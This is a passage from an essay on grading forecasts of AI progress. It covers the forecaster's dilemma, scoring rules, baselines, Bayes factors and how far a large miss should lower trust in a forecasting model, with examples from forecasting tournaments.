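*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines to show how common it is to judge forecasts only after disasters. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. A forecaster judged this way does best by always predicting disaster, which the paper calls the forecaster's dilemma.

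Its simulation shows how strong the effect can be. Each simulated result is the sum of a signal, which a good forecaster can know in advance, and noise, which nobody can. The signal accounts for a third of the variance and the noise for two thirds, and the results as a whole follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three forecasters predict 10,000 of these results:

- The perfect forecaster knows the signal and reports a bell curve centred on it, with exactly the right width.
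- The unconditional forecaster ignores the signal and reports the same overall bell curve every time.
- The extremist knows the signal too, but adds 2.5 to it every time.

The table gives average penalties, so lower is better in every column. The log score appears with its sign flipped.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all results | Log penalty, all results | CRPS, top 5% only | Log penalty, top 5% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
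| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist does by far the worst over all the results, but among the highest 5%, those above 1.64, it beats the perfect forecaster under both rules.

This happens because a very high result usually takes both a high signal and lucky noise. Results above 1.64 average 2.06, and only a third of that, 0.69, comes from the signal. The perfect forecaster's curves are therefore centred about 1.4 too low on these questions, while the extremist's are centred at about 3.2, only 1.1 too high.

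The effect depends on how predictable the results are. If the signal had explained more than about 39% of the variance, the perfect forecaster would have had the lower squared error even among the top 5%. Lerch and colleagues also found that the ranking is correct when the signal is strong. People who correctly predict extremes deserve more credit in a field where skilled forecasters can foresee them.

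### Why selection makes a proper rule improper

Suppose a grader multiplies each score by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the result *y*. Grading only extreme results is the special case where *w* is 1 for an extreme result and 0 for any other. A forecaster who believes the density *g* and reports *f* then expects

∫ *w*(*y*) *g*(*y*) *S*(*f*, *y*) d*y*,

where *S* is the proper rule. Apart from a constant, this is the score that the forecaster would expect if results came from a different density, proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*). Since *S* is proper, the best report is that other density, and it differs from what the forecaster believes.

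Forecaster A from the earlier examples, whose bell curve is centred on 30, gives a benchmark score a 2.3% chance of reaching 40. If A knows that the grader will only look at results of 40 or more, A should put all its probability there. This makes A's curve 44 times higher in that range and improves A's log score by ln 44, or 3.8 nats, on every graded question. A is not penalised for treating a 1-in-44 event as certain, because results below 40 are never graded.

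Grading only surprising outcomes can also favor the worse forecaster when the forecasts are yes-or-no predictions of AI milestones. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 20% chance of arriving by a deadline. A careful forecaster says 20% for each, and an enthusiast says 90%. Twenty arrive, and a magazine grades only the forecasts for those 20. The careful forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the enthusiast gets 0.01, where lower is better. Over all 100 milestones, the careful forecaster scores 0.16 and the enthusiast 0.65.

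Selecting forecasts by the probability they gave doesn't bias the grade. A grader can take every milestone to which someone gave 90% and check whether about nine in ten were reached. The forecaster set those probabilities before anyone knew the results, so luck didn't affect which milestones were selected.

### Economists who predicted the extremes

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared a simple statistical model, which assumes that the economy's volatility is constant, with a flexible one that lets it change. Over all quarters, the flexible model had the better CRPS for the current quarter, at 0.292 against 0.330. In the weakest tenth of quarters, the simple model was slightly ahead on CRPS and clearly ahead on the log score. The simple model generally gave wider ranges, which made its scores a little worse in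 most quarters but better in recessions.

Judging only extreme quarters also gave an absurd result for inflation. All four models in the study seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

Human forecasters show the pattern too. The paper cites Denrell and Fang's work on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, in which those who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. It also cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the experts who got the most media attention were less accurate.

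One correct prediction of an extreme event is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose that 5 forecasters out of 100 can foresee half of all extreme events, 10 others predict an extreme event every time, and the rest never do. When an extreme event happens, 12 or 13 people will have predicted it, and only two or three of them will have had any insight. The 10 are wrong in ordinary years, so a grader can easily tell the two groups apart by looking at those years too. Eric Schmidt's prediction that AI would soon solve famous mathematics problems should likewise be checked against his other predictions.

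### Giving extremes more weight on every question

Some people care mostly about extreme outcomes and want grades that reflect this. They can have them, as long as the weight is attached to the thresholds and not to the results. CRPS adds up a Brier score at every possible threshold *z*. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each of those Brier scores by a weight that the grader chose in advance:

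twCRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

If *w*(*z*) is 1 from 40 upwards and 0 below, the score covers only the forecaster's probabilities of passing 40, 41, 42 and so on. A question that ends at 25 still counts, because anyone who gave a high chance of passing 40 gets a penalty. The rule is proper because the Brier score at each threshold is proper and the weights don't depend on the outcome.

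In an invented example, forecasters A and J compete to predict the results of 44 similar benchmarks. J always gives a bell curve centred on 45 with a standard deviation of 5. A's curve is right. One result reaches 42, and the other 43 results stay below 40.

| Penalty | A | J |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS, only the result of 42 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, the result of 42 | 1.94 | 1.83 |
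| Threshold-weighted CRPS, each result below 40 | 0.0005 | 2.98 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, average of all 44 | 0.04 | 2.95 |

A grader who looks only at the surprise prefers J by a wide margin. The weighted score still gives J a small lead on that question, but penalizes J for 43 false alarms. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting thresholds above 1.64 likewise returned the perfect forecaster to first place, with a penalty of 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist.

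The threshold-weighted CRPS is less useful for measuring how badly a forecast missed. If a benchmark ends at 80, A's penalty is 39.9 and the less certain B's is 39.8. These are nearly the same because both forecasters gave a 2.3% chance of passing 40 and neither can lose more than one point per threshold. A log score restricted to the tail separates them. It is the ordinary log score for results of 40 or more, and the logarithm of the probability of staying below 40 for all other results. Both forecasters get −0.02 when the result is below 40, but B leads by 31 nats when it is 80.

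### What the weights can't do

According to Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores are usually no better than ordinary ones at showing who understands extremes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic theorem of statistics, implies that when one of two competing forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is compares their total log scores over all the data, without giving any of it extra weight. In the paper's experiments, tests that used weighted scores were no better on the whole than tests that used ordinary ones.

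In one experiment, the true distribution had a fat tail, meaning that extreme results were fairly common. One forecast allowed for this, and the other had a thin tail. As the researchers raised the threshold, fewer results passed it, and the weighted scores increasingly favoured the thin-tailed forecast, even though it was worse. If no results land in the extreme region, the forecast that gave that region the least probability gets the best grade.

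This is a serious problem for forecasts of the most dramatic AI outcomes. Suppose 20 independent questions are each about an event with a 2% chance of happening. The chance that none of the events happens is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. So about two times out of three, a forecaster who said 0% every time will get a better grade than one who correctly said 2%. The difference is only 0.4 nats over all 20 questions, and a grader shouldn't draw conclusions from it.

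### Are forecasters generally too slow?

People know about the large forecasting misses on MATH, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems partly because they were surprising, and partly because questions settle sooner when the event comes early. A fair test of whether forecasters underestimate technological progress needs a list of questions written before the results were known, such as the one from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute has graded all 38 of those questions that had settled by the middle of 2025, which cover AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

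AI progress was faster than both groups expected. Progress in climate technology was slower.

| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters expected about 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected about 60 times as much. Both misses are enormous, but they make a less interesting story than a gold medal won earlier than forecast.

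Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them look like better forecasters on the AI questions and worse ones on the climate questions. The two groups of experts were mostly different people, so the most likely explanation is that specialists tend to be hopeful about their own subject. Anyone who had graded only the AI questions would have concluded that experts forecast better than superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance.

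Participants' accuracy on these questions also gives little help in deciding whose views about human extinction to believe, because its correlations with their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

Metaculus' AI forecasts don't consistently underestimate progress either. The older analysis mentioned earlier found weak evidence that Metaculus users overestimated AI progress, and the small crowd that forecast FrontierMath for 2025 was also far too high. On numeric AI questions, the community's worst results came from probability distributions that were too narrow, which leads to large misses in both directions. Metaculus also had an algorithm that made the crowd's forecasts more confident. It scored about the same as the original forecasts on CRPS but worse on the log score, because it increased the crowd's overconfidence.

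The largest sample comes from a 2026 *PNAS* study by a Tel Aviv University team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the team checked 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years and twelve subject areas. They came from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where the price of a contract serves as the probability of the event. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The team's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when forecasters had little information.

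In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) wrote "Can't beat that" about the overall result. But the average hides errors in particular subjects. According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for events in elections.

On technology, a sample of this size points in the opposite direction from the famous AI misses, but the two findings are compatible. The study covers technology in general and measures how often events happened, so a benchmark score far beyond a threshold would count as a single "yes". Many technology questions also depend on a company releasing a product or customers buying it by a certain date, which often happens late, while a benchmark record needs only one strong system.

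The evidence does support a narrower claim, that forecasters since 2021 have mostly underestimated how well language models would do on tests of knowledge, mathematics and hacking. Even for AI there are exceptions, since forecasters in the AI Digest survey overestimated some results and underestimated others. These samples don't support adding a few years of progress to every technology forecast.

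### Comparing a forecast with a baseline

A forecaster may miss by a lot because the forecast was poor or because the question was very hard. One way to tell is to grade a simple method on the same question. The usual choices are "no change", which predicts that the quantity will stay the same, and trend extrapolation, which predicts that its recent growth will continue.

A skill score expresses the comparison as a single number. For any penalty where 0 is perfect, such as CRPS or the distance between the forecast and the result,

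skill = 1 − (forecaster's penalty / baseline's penalty).

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means one no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means one worse than the baseline. The log score has no fixed zero, so the grader should subtract the baseline's log score instead of dividing by it.

Three questions from the AI Digest survey show how the comparison changes the picture. The misses are in percentage points.

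| Question | Median forecaster's miss | No-change miss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 20.0 | 47.0 | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 | 9.2 | 0.23 |
| Public concern about technology | 1.4 | 0.2 | −5.1 |

The miss on Cybench was the largest, yet the forecasters had predicted more than half of the change. The miss on public concern was tiny, but they would have done much better by predicting no change. Averaging the three skill scores gives −1.4, because the public concern score dominates. Adding up the misses before dividing gives 0.50, which is more sensible here because all three questions are measured in percentage points.

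Individual superforecasters and experts in the tournament did not beat either baseline over the 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But many of those questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple methods predict very well. The participants did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this pooled forecast beat the no-change baseline, and none that it beat the trend baseline.

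These results don't mean that trend extrapolation would have predicted AI well. A method can score best overall on 38 questions, most with little change, and still do badly on the few with rapid change. Grading only those few would repeat the forecaster's dilemma, so a grader who wants separate results for AI should choose the questions by subject beforehand and keep the AI questions where little happened.

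If the baseline missed by as much as the forecaster did, the miss is weak evidence against that forecaster in particular. Perhaps everyone relied on the same assumption, or nobody could have predicted the outcome. The miss still matters to people who made plans based on the forecast, and it should make them doubt the baseline too.

The choice of baseline can change a forecast's grade. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon fell between a slower trend that implied just under 20 hours and a faster one that implied about 46. The provisional result is about 40. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's skill is at least 0.26 against the slower trend and −2.7 against the faster one. Both trends were reasonable baselines in January, so a grader who chooses between them in December can make the forecast look good or bad. The baseline therefore has to be fixed at the same time as the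 question.

### When extremes deserve more weight

There is a good argument for giving some outcomes more weight than others. As Nassim Taleb's point about payoffs implies, a forecaster who is right about a hundred quiet years and wrong about one catastrophe may have been useless to the people who relied on the forecasts. In AI, failing to foresee a dangerous capability could do far more harm than a false alarm. On this view, grading every question equally rewards skill at predicting things that hardly matter.

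The argument justifies putting extra weight on the tail, but not grading only the catastrophes, because anyone deciding whether to act on a warning also needs to know how often the forecaster gives false ones. Threshold weights emphasize the tail and still count false warnings if the grader sets the weights in advance and applies them to every question. They suit a government office that only has to prepare for rapid progress. They work only with enough questions for some results to land in the tail. Otherwise, forecasters who gave the tail little probability will score best.

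It is often simpler to grade forecasts without counting the resources spent on preparing or lost by being unprepared. Suppose preparing for a capability uses 1 unit of resources and being caught unprepared would lose 100. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 1%, so A's honest 2.3% is enough to act on. Rewarding J for calling the same event likely would not help the planner, and it would leave the planner unable to tell a 2% risk from a 50% one.

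The ordinary log score over every question is the better guide to whom to believe about AI in general. It also accounts for extremes, because it heavily penalizes confident misses. Studying the surprises separately is still useful for finding out what a forecaster's reasoning left out.

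## How much a large miss should lower trust in a forecasting model

How much a miss should lower trust in a forecasting model depends on how well the alternatives did, because people who stop trusting one model have to put their trust somewhere else, even if the alternative is only a vague sense that something else is going on. The invented benchmark result of 80 was a terrible miss for both forecasters A and B, but it should have raised most people's trust in B. B had given that result about 40 trillion times the probability A had, so even somebody who strongly favoured A beforehand had good reason to switch.

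### Trust moves to a rival

Suppose somebody thinks model A is right with probability P(A) and model B with probability P(B). After a result *y*, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(B | *y*) / P(A | *y*) = P(B) / P(A) × *f*_B(*y*) / *f*_A(*y*).

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, the number of times more probable B made the result than A did. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

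log of new odds = log of old odds + (log score of B − log score of A).

The difference between two models' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Dawid and Musio (2014) start from this identity in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*. I. J. Good, who proposed the log score, called the difference the weight of evidence.

Two models forecast how many times AI capability will double in the next year. The steady model's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the fast model's is centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster gives the steady model a 90% chance of being right and the fast model 10%, and then four doublings occur. The steady model's log score is −4.57 and the fast model's is −0.92. The difference is 3.65, so the Bayes factor in favour of the fast model is *e*^3.65, or about 39. The odds move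 from 9 to 1 against the fast model to 4.3 to 1 in its favour, which is a probability of 81%.

| Doublings | Log score, steady | Log score, fast | Bayes factor for fast | New probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.57 | −8.92 | 0.013 | 0.1% |
| 2 | −0.57 | −2.92 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 3 | −1.57 | −1.42 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 4 | −4.57 | −0.92 | 39 | 81% |
| 5 | −9.57 | −1.42 | 3,500 | 99.7% |

The steady model predicted two doublings, so it gets the same score whether there are 0 or 4. But it loses most of its credibility after four doublings and becomes more credible after none, because the fast model did far worse in that case.

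The starting probabilities matter too. Someone who had given the fast model 1% should move to only 28% after four doublings, while someone who had given it 50% should move to 97%. For the person who started at 10%, the remaining 19% is the chance that the steady model was right and the four doublings were an unlikely outcome.

*Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Dawid, describes several ways to test a model without comparing it to a rival, including a check on whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts. These tests can show that a model is wrong, but not what to believe instead. A practical answer is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the steady model gets 85%, the fast model 10%, and a flat distribution from 0 to 10 doublings the last 5%. Observing four doublings would change these probabilities to 16%, 74% and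 9%. Observing eight would put 99.7% on the flat distribution, which is sensible because neither model explains that outcome well.

### How far to revise inside one model

A miss can also change a model's own forecasts. In the steady model, the rate is uncertain, with a best estimate of 2 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the rate were known, luck and measurement error would scatter any one year's count around it, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. Variances add, so the forecast for one year has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

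When a result arrives, the best new estimate of the rate is the old one plus a share of the surprise:

revision = gain × (result − forecast),

gain = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

The gain here is 0.25 / 0.5, or one half. Observing four doublings is a surprise of 2, so the estimate rises by 1, from 2 to 3. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the gain would be 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2, and the estimate would rise only to 2.4.

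For time horizons, the larger noise seems more realistic. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implied a measurement error of about 0.9 doublings. A forecaster who revises fully after each new point on METR's chart uses a gain of 1, which makes sense only if the measurements have no noise.

The formula shrinks the steady model's uncertainty about the rate from 0.50 to 0.35 whether the result is 2 or 20, so a forecaster who had just missed by 2.8 standard deviations would become more confident. That is correct if both variances were right to begin with, but a huge surprise is a reason to doubt them. Comparing models guards against this overconfidence. In the example, the average forecast of the two models, weighted by their probabilities, rises from 2.2 doublings a year to 0.19 × 3 + 0.81 × 4, or 3.8, and most of the change comes from giving more weight to the other model.

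### Grading a model that learns

If the steady model revises its estimate every year, a grader has to decide which version to grade. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out an approach he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster predicts the next result, sees it, and then predicts the one after, and the grader adds up the scores. Only the forecasts actually made count, not what the model would have forecast if events had gone differently or how convincing its theory is.

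With the log score, each model's total is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of results, and the difference between two models' totals is a log Bayes factor. The comparison is meaningful even if neither model is true, because it measures which one predicted better.

Suppose a second year also brings four doublings. The steady model's forecast for that year is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.61, and it scores −1.76. If the fast model's curve is unchanged, it scores −0.92 again. The Bayes factor for the second year is only 2.3, which raises the fast model's probability from 81% to 91%. If the steady model had kept its original forecast, it would have scored −4.57 again, and the fast model's probability would now be 99.4%. A model that misses badly can therefore keep some credibility by adjusting its forecast, rather than losing nearly all of it by repeating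 the same one.

### A jump or a faster rate

Four doublings in a year could mean that progress now runs at four a year. They could also mean that progress still runs at two and a one-time event added the rest, such as a company applying a method that others had overlooked. A one-time jump puts capability two doublings ahead of the old path but doesn't change the forecast of growth in later years. If the rate has risen to four, the lead grows by two doublings every year.

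Forecast dates depend heavily on whether the surprise was a one-time jump or a faster rate. Suppose a milestone is 16 doublings away, which is eight years at the old rate. After four doublings in the first year, 12 remain. They take another six years if the surprise was a jump and progress returns to the old rate, or another three if the rate has doubled. The jump makes every later milestone arrive one year earlier.

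One year's result can't show whether the model's growth rate was wrong or the result was noise. The gain formula divides the surprise between these two explanations, provided the forecaster counts possible jumps as part of the noise. A second year of data helps a lot if the noise is small. If that year also brings four doublings, the new result is about 3,000 times as probable under a rate of four doublings a year as under a rate of two, assuming the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. With a standard deviation of 1, it is only about seven times as probable.

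The Hypermind crowd's record on MATH looks like a mixture of an early jump and later progress at something under twice the expected rate, which together fit the numbers better than either does alone. In log-odds, the gain by June 2022 was 3.9 times what the crowd had expected. Over the next year, the crowd's original curve implied a rise of 0.60, and the actual rise was 0.82, or 1.4 times as much. About nine tenths of the 2023 miss was therefore already there in 2022. From 2023 to 2025, the original curve implied a rise of 1.40, and the actual rise was about 2.76, based on a system's score of 97.3% on a 500-problem subset. That last figure is uncertain because log-odds are unstable so close to 100% and the subset may not match the full test.

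When there are too few data points to tell a one-time jump from a rising rate of progress, knowing the cause of the miss helps. Eli Lifland, a contestant, wrote in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would make once GPT-3 drew attention to language models. Researchers can make the easy improvements to a neglected benchmark only once, so this explanation suggests a jump. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, however, the cause gets stronger each year and the rate should rise.

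Forecasters erred in both directions on FrontierMath. Some read too much into o3's sudden record and guessed too high for the end of 2025, while several LEAP panelists thought the fastest progress was over and guessed far too low for 2027.

### From "almost no probability" to "distrust it"

People often argue that a model gave a result almost no probability, so nobody should trust it any more. The argument needs five premises:

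1. The distribution was the model's own.
2. The result measures what the model forecast.
3. A rival did better.
4. Nobody picked the question because its result was surprising.
5. The misses are separate pieces of evidence.

Each of them can fail, and a failure usually weakens the conclusion without destroying it.

#### Whose distribution was it?

The forecasting tool or the grader sometimes shapes part of the forecast curve. Hypermind capped the width of some forecasts, and surveys that collect three percentiles leave the grader to draw the tails. When a forecast misses by a lot, the tails determine the Bayes factor. Suppose the steady model's owner had meant to put 5% of the probability on an even spread from 0 to 10 doublings, but the form didn't allow it. With that 5% included, a result of 5 would give a Bayes factor of 48 in favour of the fast model, instead of 3,500.

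Tails that are too short are harder to excuse when forecasters could have drawn them longer. Metaculus lets people combine several curves. On its numeric questions, Lifland found that too many results fell among the 5% of values he had thought least likely, and he concluded that his tails were not long enough. Yet nearly all of his yes-or-no forecasts below 5% or above 95% had turned out right. A good record on yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't guarantee that the same person's curves are wide enough.

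#### Did the result measure the right thing?

The AI Digest forecasters' median on RE-Bench nearly matched the reported result, but that result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast was too low.

Scores can also be too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, so it may have seen the test during training. This doesn't excuse the Hypermind crowd's miss, because their question asked for the best score, however a system got it. But it does make the miss somewhat weaker evidence that the crowd misjudged what AI systems know.

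Allowing for bad data limits how strong the evidence from one result can be. If there is a 5% chance that the reported number is an error and could be anything from 0 to 10, the Bayes factor for the fast model can't exceed about 77, however extreme the result. That would raise the model's probability from 10% to 90% at most.

#### Was there a better rival?

A rival model is easy to invent after seeing the result. A curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 beats the steady model by a factor of 386, but nobody had a reason beforehand to centre such a narrow curve on 4 instead of 1.25 or 7.5. Splitting the same starting probability among 40 of these curves, spaced a quarter of a doubling apart, reduces their joint Bayes factor to about 10. Dawid's slides give the rule "No peeping", meaning that the forecast has to come before the result.

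On MATH in 2022, the crowd's most obvious rivals did worse than the crowd. Jacob Steinhardt and, by his account, most machine learning researchers had expected even slower progress. In *AI forecasting one year in*, his review of the first results, Steinhardt recalls that at least one person had called the benchmark pointless because it was too far beyond what AI systems could do. Someone choosing between the crowd and the researchers should have shifted trust toward the crowd, even though its own miss was enormous. No one seems to have entered a rival forecast based on how quickly AI systems had improved on earlier language benchmarks.

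If every named rival failed too, that is only a partial defense of the model, because the flat "something else" curve becomes more probable. People who relied on the model should still prepare for a wider range of outcomes.

#### Did someone choose the question for its surprise?

Grading only surprising outcomes favours forecasters who always predict extremes (the forecaster's dilemma) and also distorts the Bayes factor. Suppose a journalist searches hundreds of forecasts like the steady model's and writes only about years with four doublings or more. With so many to choose from, the journalist was bound to find one. The fair comparison then uses only the part of each model's probability curve from 4 upwards, rescaled to total 100%.

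On that basis, a result of exactly 4 favours the steady model by 5.5 to 1, because the steady model implies that results past the bar will be only just past it. A result of 5 favours the fast model by 16 to 1. A reader who knows how the journalist chose the story should therefore ignore that the result passed 4 and look at how far past it went.

#### How many misses are there really?

Five misses on five benchmarks sound like five pieces of evidence. If the errors share a cause, they are worth fewer. When *n* errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is as uncertain as the average of

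*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent errors. With five errors and a correlation of 0.7, that is 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3. Even an unlimited number of such errors would count as only 1 / 0.7, or 1.4.

Suppose all five results landed two standard deviations above the forecasts. If the errors were independent, an average that high would happen about four times in a million. If their correlation were 0.7, it would happen about once in 90, which is worth taking seriously but far from enough to refute the model.

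Correlated misses may be weak evidence about a forecaster's general skill, but they are still very useful for predicting the next result of the same kind. Under the formula Dawid gives for equally correlated quantities, a sixth forecast should move 92% of the way from the old expectation to the average of the five results.

The real correlation between forecast errors is hard to know. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. But in 2025 the median forecast was too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. These opposite errors suggest a correlation well below 0.7 for that survey, though five errors are too few to estimate it.

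Agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. RAND's report treats the shift towards earlier dates for AGI as a strong signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way. It also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. If the correlation were 0.7, the three methods would provide as much evidence as 1.25 independent ones.

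### Only the timing was off

Forecasters seldom accept that a miss counts against them. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for two decades, and his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* lists the defences they offered when their predictions failed, all of which are sometimes fair.

| Defence | Fair when |
|---|---|
| "Only the timing was off" | The forecast gave real probability to other dates, and the forecaster commits to a new one |
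| "Something outside the forecast interfered" | The forecaster wrote down that condition beforehand |
| "It almost happened" | The forecaster also counts the times they were almost wrong |
| "The unlikely thing happened" | It happens about as often as the stated probabilities imply |
| "It was the right mistake to make" | The forecaster kept the warning separate from the probability |
| "Nobody can predict these things" | The curve was already wide |

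The most common defence of a missed AI forecast is that only the timing was wrong, but repeated timing misses should still lower trust in the forecaster's model. Suppose one forecaster says every year that a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving within 12 months, while another says 30%. After three years without it, the first forecaster's log scores total −4.8 and the second's −1.1, so the evidence favours the second by 43 to 1. Anyone who thought the two equally credible at the start should now give the first about a 2% chance of having the better model, even though each year's excuse may have sounded reasonable.

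A forecaster who gave a whole distribution over dates usually doesn't need the defence, because the score already gives credit for the probability on later dates. The defence is also fair when the user's decisions don't depend on the date. RAND's report takes this view of Daniel Kokotajlo's shift from about 2027 to about 2030, which it calls "a distinction of limited operational consequence" for decision-makers. It argues that what matters is how much nearer informed estimates are now than five years earlier, when dates of 2050 or later were common.

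That is reasonable for deciding whether to prepare at all, but less convincing for deciding what to prepare, since the same report warns that many preparations wouldn't mature in time if AGI came within a few years. A programme that takes three years to build would be too late in that case, though it could still be useful if AGI came later. Forecasters who claim credit for being a year early should also count being three years late against themselves.

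The Bayes factor is best at handling the defence that "the unlikely thing happened." After four doublings, 19% trust in the steady model remains, and its owner can use the defence only to that extent. If the owner needs it again the following year, much less trust will remain.

### From next year's benchmark to the next 30 years

Most people care about short-run forecasts because they hope to learn whom to believe about the long run. Lifland publicly revised his long-run forecast in 2022, partly because of the MATH result. He had put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at roughly 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. He raised the 2036 figure to about 20% and moved his median to around 2050. His other reasons were Kokotajlo's work and doubts about his own scepticism.

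Doubling a probability from 10% to 20% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 2.25. Lifland in effect thought a MATH score of 50% in 2022 would be 2.25 times as probable in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it comes later. The factor is small because such a score could easily occur in either world. The miss also came to about 35 nats of excess surprise for a bell curve, but that counts against the crowd's narrow curve for one benchmark.

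Even so, he called the method "very brittle" because he was adjusting by how surprised he felt, without a clear model of which capabilities were still missing.

A commenter argued that forecasters should expect human-level AI sooner, since progress was faster than forecast in every miss. But because detailed reasoning about AI kept failing, the commenter thought they should also rely more on how long hard technical problems usually take. The commenter's rough starting point was a median of 35 years, or about 2057, which is later than Lifland's 2050. The commenter would shorten it somewhat because machine learning was moving quickly. Lifland replied that a few data points shouldn't move anyone far, though he thought falling back on general rates of progress was sensible.

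Later events support the first lesson for milestones close to the benchmark. Lifland also moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, which cut his expected wait from 25 years to 11. The actual wait was three. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's review was surprised that the Metaculus forecast for the same milestone had hardly changed. MATH and the Olympiad both test competition mathematics, so a miss on one should have strongly affected forecasts of the other. Nobody can yet make the same check for transformative AI.

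#### The panel after a year of surprises

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

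| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages come from people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so a change in who answered can't explain the shift. About 74% of individuals moved by less than one level from their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

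These changes are small for a period in which AI had beaten several of the panel's forecasts. Panelists had some justification, since a benchmark record is weak evidence about society in 2040, just as MATH was weak evidence about 2036. The survey also doesn't show how far the panel's dates for AGI moved, because it repeated only the impact question. In 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

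Long-run dates can also move for reasons unrelated to evidence. According to RAND's report, the median date that a large survey of AI researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task became 13 years earlier in one year, moving to 2047. Changing the wording of such a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The survey's median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, which wording alone is less likely to explain.

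#### Accurate people, no particular view of the future

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people answered short-run and long-run questions, so their accuracy on the first could be compared with their views on the second. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either the specialists or the superforecasters towards the other side. The results did not settle the disagreement either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and views on long-run risks.

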